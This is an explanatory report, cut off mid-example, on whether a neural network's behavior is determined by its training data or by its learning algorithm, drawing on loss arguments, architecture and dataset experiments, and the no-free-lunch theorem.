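# Does training data or the learning algorithm determine what a neural network does?

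## What goes into a trained network, and what people call its algorithm

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Programmers specify the sequence of calculations but leave most of the numbers in them unset. A second program then sets those numbers by working through a large collection of examples, the training data. Such networks recognize images, write text, play Go and predict how proteins fold. Since programmers don't write out this behavior themselves, people disagree about where it comes from. Some credit the training data, while others credit the design of the network and the training procedure. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement, but another part arises because people use the word "algorithm" for different things.

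### Units, weights and architecture

A network consists of many small calculating units. A unit with three inputs computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the inputs and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, which set how strongly each input counts. The bias b shifts the total up or down. The activation function f is a simple nonlinear function that the designer picks in advance. Without it, stacking units would gain nothing, because a linear function of linear functions is still linear. Engineers usually say "weights" for all the adjustable numbers, biases included.

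Wolfram's *Deep Learning Methods*, a textbook chapter, describes a small network in which two input numbers pass through three layers of four units each, and every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The first layer has 2 × 4 = 8 weights and four biases, and the whole network has 52 of these adjustable numbers. The chapter gives a figure of about 175 billion for GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

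A network's architecture consists of its layers, their connections and the operations they perform, but not the values of its weights. Ordinary training changes only those values. Engineers can also search automatically for better architectures, but Wolfram notes that this takes so much time that they do it separately from training.

### A training run, step by step

An engineer first chooses an architecture. The computer then gives every weight a random starting value, drawn for example from a bell curve centered on zero. The values are random because if all the units of a layer started with identical weights, they would compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and remain copies of one another. The network already produces outputs at this stage, but they are useless.

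Next the computer takes a small batch of training examples and runs the forward pass on each, which is the calculation that turns an input into an output with the weights as they stand. It compares the outputs with the correct answers by means of a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. For a network that sorts inputs into classes the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −log P(correct class)

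where P is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. With four classes, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of −log 0.25, or about 1.39. If it puts 90% on the right class, the loss falls to about 0.11.

The optimizer now changes the weights. In its simplest form, gradient descent, it computes for every weight how much the average loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

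new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The engineer chooses the step size η, called the learning rate, along with other settings. Other optimizers refine the step. Adam, the usual choice for language models, scales it separately for each weight, based on the slopes computed for that weight so far. All layers change together, so later layers adapt to what earlier layers have begun to compute.

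The computer repeats this with the next batch, often for many thousands of steps. When the loss stops falling or the budget runs out, the engineer stops the run. The network then uses the same weights to compute every output until someone trains it again.

### Why chance is a third factor

One line sums up the run:

weights = L(data, seed)

L, the learning algorithm, is everything except data and chance that turns training data into weights: the architecture, the loss, the optimizer with its settings, and the rule for choosing starting weights. The seed is the number from which the computer generates its random numbers. The same seed produces the same sequence of "random" draws, as *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, so a run can be repeated if everything else stays the same.

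The decision to choose starting weights and shuffle data at random is part of the learning algorithm, L, but the particular random draw is not. Two laboratories can use the same L and the same data and still end with different weights because their draws differed. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) counts chance as part of the algorithm, listing random starting weights and shuffled data among its design decisions.

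In a typical training run, chance affects the starting weights, the order of the examples and data augmentation, which randomly alters training images (by cropping them, for example) to get more variety from the same collection. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gives each of these its own seed, and when all three seeds were fixed, every run produced the same network. Some architectures add another source of randomness, dropout, which sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero during training.

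A seed does not control every source of chance in a training run. In experiments in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), which removed all randomness from the training procedure, networks trained on an ordinary processor made identical predictions. On a graphics processor, the kind of chip used for most training, the weights diverged between runs within 100 steps because low-level software sacrifices exact repeatability for speed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation, and notes that an engineer can switch this effect on or off but cannot control it with a seed. So the equation is exact only if "seed" stands for every chance element of a run, including differences in rounding.

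### A unit that computes AND or OR

The smallest useful example has a single unit with one adjustable number, b. The unit receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

| x₁ | x₂ | sum with b = −1.5 | output | sum with b = −0.5 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
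| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With b = −1.5 the unit computes the logical function AND (both inputs are 1), and with b = −0.5 it computes OR (at least one input is 1). Changing b changes the function the unit computes but not its layout or arithmetic.

Training can produce either value of b. In this example, b starts at 0.5 and training goes through the four inputs in the order of the table. If the unit outputs 1 where the data has 0, the rule subtracts 1 from b, and if it outputs 0 where the data has 1, the rule adds 1. This is a simplified version of the perceptron rule of the 1950s. Gradient descent would fail here because the slope of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 is zero almost everywhere. With AND as the data, the unit gets the first input wrong and b drops to −0.5. It also gets the second wrong, so b drops to −1.5, and it makes no more mistakes. With OR as the data, b also drops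 to −0.5 after the first input, but it stays there because the unit gets every later input right. The two runs use the same learning algorithm and starting value, but their data sets differ in two of the four labels.

Chance has only a minor effect so far. If b starts at 0.2, the runs end with b at −1.8 and −0.8. These values are different, but the trained networks still compute AND and OR.

That changes when the data has a gap. If the last line is removed from the AND data, the unit never trains on the input (1, 1), and the three remaining labels are all 0. A run that starts with b at 0.5 again ends at −1.5, and the unit outputs 1 on the missing input. A unit that starts with b at −3 makes no mistakes on the three examples, so b stays at −3 and the output on the missing input is 0. Both units fit the data perfectly, and the starting value alone determines their output on the missing input.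 Real training sets have much larger gaps, since they leave out almost every possible input.

### Three things that people call "the algorithm"

When someone says that two networks "run the same algorithm", they may mean the learning algorithm L, which in the example consists of the unit's layout, the starting rule and the correction rule. By definition, L stays the same when only the data changes. In practice, an engineer who doubles the training data will often also train for more steps or enlarge the network, which changes L too.

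The phrase may also refer to the forward pass. Here the answer depends on whether the numbers count as part of the calculation. The sequence of operations (add the inputs, add b, compare with 0) is the same for the AND unit and the OR unit, and in most networks it is the same whatever the training data was, but the values that enter the operations differ. Programmers face the same ambiguity when one program reads its settings from two different files. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, Stephen Wolfram includes the numbers when he describes what a network does. He writes that the function it computes depends on its weights and biases, along with its architecture and activation function. In the uncommon networks that have loops and conditional branches, the trained weights can influence which operations the computer carries out, so even the sequence may vary with the training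 data.

The remaining candidate is the learned algorithm, the procedure that the trained weights carry out when the network solves a task. The example suggests that changing only the data can change this algorithm, since one unit checks whether both inputs are on and the other checks whether any input is on. But both units can also be described as counting the inputs that are on and comparing the count with a threshold, which makes them one procedure with two settings. The two descriptions are equally accurate, so whether the algorithm changed depends on how finely one divides algorithms. This matters little for a single unit, but in a network with billions of weights, a difference only in settings may cover nearly everything of interest that the network does.

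It is unclear whether large networks learn algorithms that a person could describe. Wolfram thinks that they typically do not, and that training settles on complicated computations that happen to give the right results. In one of his demonstrations, he replaces the network with a grid of cells that each follow one of two simple rules. The goal is to produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. A search flips the rule of one randomly chosen cell at a time and keeps the flip unless it makes the result worse. Different runs find different solutions, most of which show no recognizable mechanism, even though a person can construct a simple solution by placing a single cell of the second rule in the right spot. The grids are tiny and the search is not gradient descent, so the demonstration is limited evidence about working networks. But it does show that a system can get every answer right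 without the tidy procedure that an engineer would have written.

Regulators of medical software have used "algorithm" in a sense that includes the weights. FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input every time and does not change with use. A frozen network can meet this definition, and retraining it on new patients changes the algorithm in this sense even if the architecture stays the same. FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource without legal force, now applies "locked" to a model whose parameters or configuration nobody can update, and describes machine learning algorithms as the procedures that train models. Under the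 current final guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, and the agency reviews the plan together with the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the underlying regulatory system evaluates a device at one point in time, on the expectation that it will stay largely unchanged.

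### Transformers, attention and circuits

Much of the evidence on learned algorithms comes from language models, nearly all of which use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. During training it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the cross-entropy from above, with the token that actually follows as the correct class, so nobody has to label the text.

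Inside the network each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which the layers then revise one after another. In most layers the revision has two parts. One is a small fully connected network like the 52-number example, applied to each position separately. The other is attention, which moves information between positions. At every position i, attention multiplies the vector by three trained matrices to obtain a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then scores each position j, up to and including i itself, by

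score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A further function, softmax, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the result at position i is the average of the values vⱼ in proportion to those shares. In the sentence "Anna lent Ben her book", the position of "her" might draw most of its information from "Anna". A layer performs several such calculations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each of them is an attention head.

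The network computes the shares afresh for every input, so they are not trained weights like the matrices behind them, which stay fixed. The formula is the same for a transformer trained on French novels and one trained on chess games, but which positions exchange information, and what they pass on, depends on the trained matrices. Researchers can therefore learn very little from the architecture about the procedure a given transformer uses to solve a given task. To find that procedure, they have to look inside the trained network for circuits, which are parts they can identify as carrying out a particular computation.

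Three answers to this report's question rely on these different senses of "algorithm". Some people hold that the architecture fixes a network's algorithm, so only the training data makes one model differ from another. Others hold that the architecture, the optimizer and the starting weights determine what a network learns from given data. A third group holds that training builds a new algorithm inside the network, and that this new algorithm depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

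## The case that the training data decides

### Betker's claim

In a blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), James Betker argued that the dataset alone determines a model's behavior. By June 2023 he had worked at OpenAI for almost a year and had trained many generative models, and he noticed how alike the training runs were, whatever settings he changed. He wrote that when models train on the same dataset, nearly every one with enough weights and training time "converges to the same point". His examples came from image generation, where he had found that models built from convolutional networks produce the same images as models built from transformers. In his view, architecture, optimizer and settings only affect how efficiently a model uses computing power to approximate the data, and names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" really refer to datasets. Simon Willison (2024) quoted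 most of the post on his blog in April 2024.

The claim applies to models that share a dataset, have enough weights, and train for long enough. Betker does not say how many weights or how much training is enough, and the post contains no measurements. He uses "the same point" to mean the same behavior, since his examples are all about outputs. Two models could therefore fit his description even if they had different weights and learned different algorithms.

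His conclusion also goes further than his observation. Network size and training length are part of the learning algorithm, so the observation supports only the view that changes to the algorithm stop mattering beyond some point. The essay *on ai scaling* defends a milder version, in which the data sets the upper limit on performance but a bad approach can still fall short of it. One of its examples is distillation, where engineers train a small model on a larger model's outputs. The small model often outperforms the larger one, although the dataset is the same.

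### What the loss rewards

There is a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose a prompt occurs many times in the training data, and "yes" follows it 70% of the time and "no" 30%. If a model assigns probability q to "yes" and the rest to "no", its average cross-entropy loss on this prompt is

loss(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

| Probability of "yes" (q) | Average loss in nats |
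|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |

The slope of this function, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7. A model that hedges at 0.5 pays 0.082 nats more than necessary, and an overconfident model at 0.9 pays 0.154 more. The same holds for any number of possible next tokens. If p stands for the probabilities in the data and q for the model's, then

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

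H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the data is, and no model can reduce it. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly.

The formula contains no term for the architecture or the optimizer. Any network that can represent the data's probabilities and trains to the minimum loss gives the same outputs on the prompts in the data. Models that only come close to the minimum must also roughly agree. By Pinsker's inequality, a model whose loss is 0.02 nats above the minimum misplaces at most 10% of its probability on average, so two such models differ by at most 20% on average. Nobody knows the minimum loss for ordinary text, so engineers can't use this bound to check how closely two real language models agree.

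### Where the argument stops

The loss is an average over the inputs in the training data, so the network's output on any other input, such as the AND unit's missing example, doesn't affect it. The cross-entropy argument therefore implies nothing about these inputs, which language models are given constantly, because most prompts longer than a few words are new.

Finite data causes a less obvious problem, because most long passages of text occur only once in a training set. Each of these passages has only one recorded continuation, so its next token has a probability of 1 in the data. A model that minimized the loss exactly would therefore recite its training text. A useful model instead gives some probability to other plausible continuations, based on similar passages elsewhere. Which passages count as similar depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its preference among functions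 that fit the training data equally well, because the loss does not define similarity. Defenders of Betker's view can reply that the target is the wider distribution that the text came from, and that more data brings every model closer to it. This may be true, but it assumes that different learning algorithms generalize in similar ways, which only experiments can show.

Training also usually ends well before the loss reaches its minimum, and how far a model gets by then depends on its architecture and optimizer. Some architectures could never reach that minimum. In a network without attention or any other link between positions, each prediction depends on the current token alone. Even with more weights and data, the network could only make the best possible guess from that one token, which is far worse than what a transformer achieves. Betker's claim about "pretty much every model" has to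 exclude such cases.

### Changing the architecture

Early support for the view came from studies of how performance grows with size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that the performance of language models "depends strongly on scale, weakly on model shape", where shape means choices such as the number of layers and their width. The finding covers variations within one family of architectures, so it doesn't show that architecture in general matters little.

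Two families of neural networks with different designs have reached similar accuracy in image recognition. In a convolutional network, each unit looks at a small patch of the image, and the same weights scan every patch. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to exchange information between them. As vision transformers became popular, many researchers came to believe that convolutional networks could not match them on very large datasets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already presented a purely convolutional design that competed with leading vision transformers on several benchmarks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues tested the belief by training convolutional networks of increasing size on JFT-4B, a very large collection of labeled images, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips.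 After further training on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers that had used similar amounts of computation. The best one classified 90.4% of the ImageNet images correctly.

A more direct test on language models followed in 2025. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analyzed over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They measured the loss of each checkpoint on two collections of text and plotted one loss against the other. The points for a given training setup lie close to a curve of the form

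L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the losses on the two collections, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that the setup could reach on them, and K and κ come from fitting the curve. The researchers then changed one ingredient, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new points fell on the old curve. If they did, the ingredient had not affected how success on one collection carries over to the other.

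Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba barely moved it. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at all earlier tokens. The table gives losses for models with about 420 million weights after about 8 billion tokens of training. MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and the test average covers MMLU and four other tasks.

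| Training data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | Loss on MMLU answers | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Mamba | 3.32 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Llama | 3.32 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | Mamba | 3.31 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
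| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

Changing the data but not the architecture changed the average test loss by up to 0.87, while changing the architecture but not the data changed it by at most 0.16. Model size, the length of text the model processes at once, and most optimizer settings made no visible difference to the curves.

Three things limit this result. The size of an effect depends on which alternatives are compared. Mamba and Llama are both designs that engineers have refined until they work well, while the datasets differ in how closely they resemble exam questions. The curves also compare models at a given loss, so an architecture that needs ten times the computation to reach that loss would still look equivalent. Finally, the researchers left out the runs that used the Adam optimizer because they generally did not converge in this setup. The choice of optimizer clearly mattered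 in those runs, but Betker's claim excludes them by assumption because it covers only models that train successfully.

### Image generators that start from the same noise

Betker's image example is easier to test than most claims about behavior. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images during training. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. If the procedure adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines which picture a given model produces, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare the results.

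Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. One was a transformer, and the others were U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image and then expand it again. The models also differed in their training procedures and in how they added noise. The researchers generated images from the same 10,000 starting noises with each model and used a copy-detection network to score how similar the models' images were. Even for the two models that agreed least, about 70% of the image pairs passed the threshold for near-copies. This strongly supports Betker's observation, although the agreement was not complete.

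For small training sets the cross-entropy argument has a close parallel. These models train on a different loss, the error in removing noise, but its minimum also depends only on the data and on how the program adds noise. In the simplest version of the process, the best guess at the clean image behind a noisy image x is

Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where the yᵢ are the training images and σ is the noise level. The guess is an average of the training images in which the ones closest to x count most. When the training set was small relative to the network, the trained models came close to this formula, and they could only reproduce training images.

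With large training sets, the models agreed with one another again. They also generated new images, so they were no longer at this minimum, and it can't explain their agreement. Zhang and colleagues believe that the models learn the distribution behind the training images. To check this, they trained a second model on images generated by a first one, and 80% of the pairs matched.

Later work suggests a more specific explanation. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that models trained on parts of a dataset with no images in common can still produce very similar images. It also cites evidence that, at many noise levels, a trained model does nearly what it would do if the data followed a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations. Two large random parts of one dataset have almost the same averages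 and correlations, which would explain much of the similarity between the models' images. If this is right, the data determines most of the outcome, but through its broad statistics and because the networks all tend to learn those statistics.

Zhang and colleagues found little of this agreement among generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones, or among variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them. They conclude that these models fail to capture the data's distribution. Another possible reason is that an adversarial network's loss does not specify which noise should produce which picture, so two models could generate the same range of pictures but match them to different noise inputs. In either case, "pretty much every model" is too broad if it means that the same input leads to the same output.

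Diffusion models also diverged on a task they weren't trained for. When the researchers used them to fill in missing parts of images, models within each family still agreed with each other, but agreement between U-Nets and transformers dropped noticeably. One explanation they offer is that the partly filled images are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. They also suspect the filling-in method, which uses the slopes of the network's outputs as well as the outputs themselves. If the first explanation is correct, the models diverged on inputs that the loss argument doesn't cover.

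### Changing the data

The other evidence comes from experiments that hold the learning algorithm fixed and vary the data. One of them concerned CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected in nearly the same way. CLIP models lose only about 6. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so it was unclear what made it more robust.

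Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of captions during training, the use of text prompts during testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption. They measured effective robustness, defined as

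ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the new test set − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet)

where β predicts the accuracy on the new set that an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score would have. This avoids giving a model credit for robustness when it is simply more accurate everywhere.

To isolate the effect of the captions, the researchers recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the website Flickr. They trained one set of models on these images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. The two sets were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP. The researchers then turned to a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does improve robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then trained it further on the 11% of images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This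 network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP training on the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar.

The other candidate causes did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. More than a hundred variations of the text prompts had no real effect, and contrastive training on ImageNet alone brought little or no gain. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more diverse training images. However, the models in these experiments were much less accurate than the original CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes this limitation and still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

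*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test bed for language models in which only the data varies. Participants choose one of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion weights, and select training text from a 240-trillion-token pool of web pages or from other sources. Standard code then trains a transformer with fixed settings and scores it on 53 tasks. The researchers ran 416 experiments as a starting point.

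In one study, models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four existing public datasets, performed similarly. Their average scores over 22 tasks ranged from 34.2 to 36.9, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. Better filtering made a larger difference. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognize good text and kept the 10% of documents it scored highest. When the classifier's examples of good text came from Wikipedia, the model trained on the filtered documents scored 35.7. When the examples were instructions with answers and popular explanations from an internet forum, the model scored 41.0. The architecture, the amount of training and the type of classifier were the same in both cases.

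Their final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, also led to higher MMLU scores than FineWeb-Edu, the strong public dataset in the table above. A 7-billion-weight model trained on 140 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu answered 26.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The same kind of model scored 38.3% when trained on as many tokens of DCLM-Baseline, slightly more than the 37.3% it reached with 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. With 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, it scored 50.8%. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the gain, since a model trained after the researchers removed overlaps with MMLU scored 52.7%, compared with 51.8% before.

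Li and colleagues did little to measure how much scores vary with the random seed, and they trained nothing above 7 billion weights. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured the variation between seeds. They trained transformers at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on 25 datasets, with three seeds for each combination of size and dataset, for a total of 1,050 models. At the largest size, scores from repeated runs on the same dataset had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some datasets on most tasks. Gaps of one point, such as those between some of the public datasets in DataComp-LM, may therefore be due to chance, but a gap of 12 points almost certainly isn't.

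DataDecide also shows that the better of two datasets for training models with 150 million weights remains better at 1 billion weights in about 80% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the exceptions come from random differences between runs. In others, which dataset is better really does depend on the size of the network.

These experiments show that data has a large effect when the learning algorithm stays fixed. Because they don't vary the algorithm, they can't show that its effect is small. A study has to vary both to compare their effects, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did.

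### Do similar scores mean similar behavior?

Most of this evidence consists of averages, which can hide large differences. Two classifiers that are both right on 90.4% of images could make their mistakes on entirely different images and so disagree on 19.2% of them. A language model's average loss can hide even more. If a model does worse by 5 nats, a very large gap, on a kind of prompt that makes up one in every 100,000 predictions, its average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues themselves leave open whether models on the same curve behave alike. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) reports that some researchers argue powerful models come to represent the world in similar ways, but similar representations would not guarantee the same answer to every prompt.

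Mamba does perform worse than the transformer on tasks that require copying from the input or learning from examples in it, such as looking up a number in a phone book included in the prompt. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* found this weakness at large training budgets, although the Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many other tasks. The Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* found that transformers copied better than Mamba models with ten times as many weights, even though both were trained on the same dataset, the Pile. This is probably because Mamba keeps a summary of fixed size, which can hold only so much of a long text. A hybrid model in the *Empirical Study*, with attention in 7% of its layers, beat the pure transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average.

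Defenders of Betker's view have two replies. They can limit the claim to typical behavior on the kind of input that the training data contains. This narrower claim is consistent with the copying results, the loss argument and the diffusion experiments, but it abandons Betker's claim that "nothing else" determines behavior. Or they can say that a Mamba model that fails at copying did not have enough weights. That reply is informative only if someone specifies in advance how many weights are enough, because otherwise any difference between two models counts as proof that one was too small. A fair test would fix a target loss beforehand and compare answers prompt by prompt, both for different architectures trained on the same data and for one architecture trained on different data. If Betker is right, models that share a dataset should agree far more often than models that share only an architecture.

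## The case that the learning algorithm decides

Any training set is finite, so many functions fit it equally well and differ only in their outputs on other inputs. The data alone can't explain why training produces one of these functions rather than another. That also depends on chance and on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

Inductive bias comes partly from the architecture, which rules out some functions entirely. A network without links between positions, for example, can't copy a word from earlier in the text. The optimizer, its settings and the rule for choosing starting weights influence which of the remaining functions the network learns. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the functions that a network could compute with some choice of weights from the smaller set that training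 can reach. Engineers add further biases when they penalize large weights or stop training early.

People who think the learning algorithm determines what a neural network does argue that the training data leaves much of the network's behavior open, and that the algorithm settles that part.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that no inductive bias is better than any other if all problems are equally likely. Suppose that every input has one of two labels, and take the average over every possible way of assigning labels to inputs. Then, for every learning algorithm,

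average error on inputs outside the training set = 1/2

Under the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (learning from labeled examples), a learner that extends the patterns in its data does no better than one that always predicts the opposite, when performance is averaged over all possible ways of labeling the unseen examples.

The AND data without its last line is a small example. The three remaining inputs all have the label 0, and the missing label, for (1, 1), can be 0 or 1.

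| Learner's output on (1, 1) | If the true label is 0 | If the true label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | right |

Whatever a learner outputs on (1, 1) is right for one completion of the data and wrong for the other. The same is true for the other seven ways of labeling the three training inputs, so every learner gets the missing input right in exactly eight of the 16 possible problems.

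The theorem gives every labeling equal weight, an assumption that critics reject. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all labelings are equally likely, each label is an independent coin flip, and the known labels carry no information about the unknown ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker conclusion that any procedure that makes predictions from data alone must have some inductive bias.

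In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured how far real data is from coin flips using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. A million labels that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the list. For random data, the chance that a program can save k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), so a saving of 20 bits or more happens less than once in 500,000 cases. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets and saved far more than 20 bits on most of them, even after counting the bits needed to store the network.

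Wolpert answers this kind of reply in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where he writes that showing real problems to be non-uniform does not, by itself, tell anyone which algorithm to use. His point is about search algorithms, which look for the best input to an unknown function, but he derives a similar result for learning, that performance depends on how well an algorithm's bias matches the problems it meets. His example is cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several methods on held-out parts of the training data and picks the one that does best. Picking the worst one would succeed just as often over all possible problems, so justifying the usual practice requires an assumption about how the methods relate to real problems.

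Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks generalized well, even though neighboring pixels in these images have no special relationship. Language models with random, untrained weights also gave higher probability to continuations that made a number sequence simple. These results are some evidence that neural networks share a general preference for simple functions, and that real data is mostly simple in the same sense.

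This makes the theorem less useful to people who think the choice of learning algorithm matters in practice. The theorem proves that a network needs an inductive bias, but if all common networks have nearly the same one, replacing one network with another may change little. The theorem can't show whether their biases are that similar.

### Three fits to one example

The smallest model with a choice to make has two weights and one training example. Let the input be x = (2, 1) and the correct output y = 5. The model is linear and has no bias term:

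prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

It fits the example perfectly whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 5, which describes a whole line of possible weights. With the loss ½(5 − prediction)², gradient descent makes the step

new (w₁, w₂) = old (w₁, w₂) + η × (5 − prediction) × (2, 1)

If the weights start at zero and η is 0.1, the first prediction is 0, and the first step is 0.1 × 5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5). The prediction is now 2.5, so the next step is half as long and brings the weights to (1.5, 0.75). Every step points in the direction (2, 1), and the weights approach (2, 1), where the prediction is exactly 5.

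A second run uses only the sign of each slope and moves both weights by the same amount. Starting from zero, the weights stay equal. Their shared value w has to satisfy 3w = 5, so they approach (5/3, 5/3) as the steps shrink. A third run uses gradient descent again but starts at (0, 5). The prediction there is already 5, so the error is zero and the weights never move.

| Optimizer | Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction for (2, 1) | Prediction for (4, 2) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
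|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Equal-sized sign steps | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The three models produce the same outputs on the training example and its multiples. On (1, 0) their outputs all differ, and nothing in the data makes one of them correct.

Researchers have proved general versions of these results for linear models. As Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, gradient descent that reaches a perfect fit always ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights, whatever the step size and whichever examples are in each batch. The closest perfect fit to (0, 0) is (2, 1), so gradient descent starting at (0, 0) ends there. If it starts at (0, 5), it stays there because that point is already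 a perfect fit.

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, proved a result about Adam and two related optimizers, AdaGrad and RMSProp. If the weights start at zero, these optimizers reach a perfect fit whose weights all have the same size, provided that one exists and its signs match the first step. The proof covers the example above, so Adam would end at (5/3, 5/3).

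An engineer could get the same result by changing the architecture. If the model applies a single weight w to both inputs, the only perfect fit is w = 5/3. Convolutional networks share weights in this way across the patches of an image. Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that redesigning the model can achieve much of what an optimizer can. They think researchers should explore both, partly because someone who continues training a large existing model can choose a new optimizer but not a new architecture.

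Wilson and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the choice of optimizer makes an enormous difference. The label y is 1 or −1, with 1 slightly more common. Each example has a first feature equal to its label, two features that are always 1, and a few features that occur in no other example. AdaGrad ends with weights of equal size τ, which are positive for the first three features. On a new example, only these three affect the output, which is therefore

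τ(y + 1 + 1) = τ(y + 2)

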